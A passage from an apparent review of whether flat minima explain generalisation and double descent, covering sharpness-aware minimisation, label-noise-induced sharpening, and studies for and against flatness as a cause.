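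They compared only networks that share a loss surface, so the results don't directly cover a width sweep. They also studied a simple model in which the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. With a suitable scaling, the model's average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute weight. Average sharpness is a good guide when only a few features matter, and worst-case sharpness is a good guide when many matter about equally.

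A theoretical result supports the same point more strongly. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma studied two-layer networks trained with squared error on inputs of d numbers, each 1 or −1, where the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

If the first layer has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), all of the flattest networks that fit the data also predict new examples well, given somewhat more than d training examples. Adding bias terms breaks this guarantee. One of the flattest solutions then gives each training example its own hidden unit, which responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero for every input it hasn't seen. Another solution, equally flat, uses four units and is right everywhere. In experiments, SAM failed to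 find a solution that generalised in this case. With simplified layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs, SAM did find one that generalised, even though flat memorising solutions still existed, so something besides flatness must have led it there.

### Sharpness as a result of the data

The labels may also affect sharpness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* solves a model in which label noise determines how sharp the trained network is. The model, a deep linear network with several outputs trained with squared error, has infinitely many equally good solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp. With small steps, stochastic gradient descent favours the solution whose gradients vary least between examples.

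That solution is the flattest one only if the noise is equally strong in every output. If one output has much noisier labels, training can reduce the variation by making that output less sensitive to the weights and the others more sensitive, which raises the total curvature. In a very deep network with two outputs, if the noise in one has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, training ends at a solution about three times as sharp as the flattest. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening in the linear model. Imbalanced noise also produced sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks and transformers.

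Label noise also raises the peak in test error, so it could make sharpness and test error move together without either affecting the other. The model doesn't prove that this happens in double descent. The usual experiments spread the wrong labels evenly over the classes, which is close to the balanced case. Once a network fits every label exactly, its gradients are zero on every example, so the preference disappears just where the second fall begins. The theory also excludes large step sizes, and therefore the edge of stability.

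### What can be said for flatness

Supporters of flatness have good replies to some of these objections. Shin and colleagues found that SAM improved on standard training in all eight tasks they tried, from image classification to an Atari game, once the networks were large enough. In ResNet18s of four sizes, stronger weight decay didn't produce the same improvement, and it made ordinary training worse for the larger networks. So SAM's benefit isn't just the effect of stronger weight decay, at least on clean labels.

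The weak correlations may also come from comparing networks trained with different recipes. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and found a strong correlation between sharpness and test error among networks with the same data augmentation. Across all 200 networks, the correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. A double-descent sweep keeps the recipe fixed, so the stronger correlation may be the relevant one. For vision transformers, however, the strong correlation didn't appear even among networks with the same augmentation.

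Another reply is that curvature at the solution is the wrong thing to measure. Measures that use larger changes to the weights, scaled to the size of each weight, did much better in comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, and adding the weight norm helped in linear regression. Wen and colleagues' results on memorising networks don't address this reply, because their proofs use the trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature at the solution.

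These replies make flatness a plausible guide for choosing among large networks that all fit their data. They support the claim that flatness causes the second fall less strongly, because weight decay and averaging remove the peak without requiring flatter networks. A direct test would train networks of finely spaced widths on noisy labels with ordinary training, with SAM, and with only the last-layer penalties that Baek and colleagues used. It would train every network to the same training loss before measuring its curvature. If the penalties lowered the peak as much as SAM did but left the networks sharper, flatness would not be the cause.
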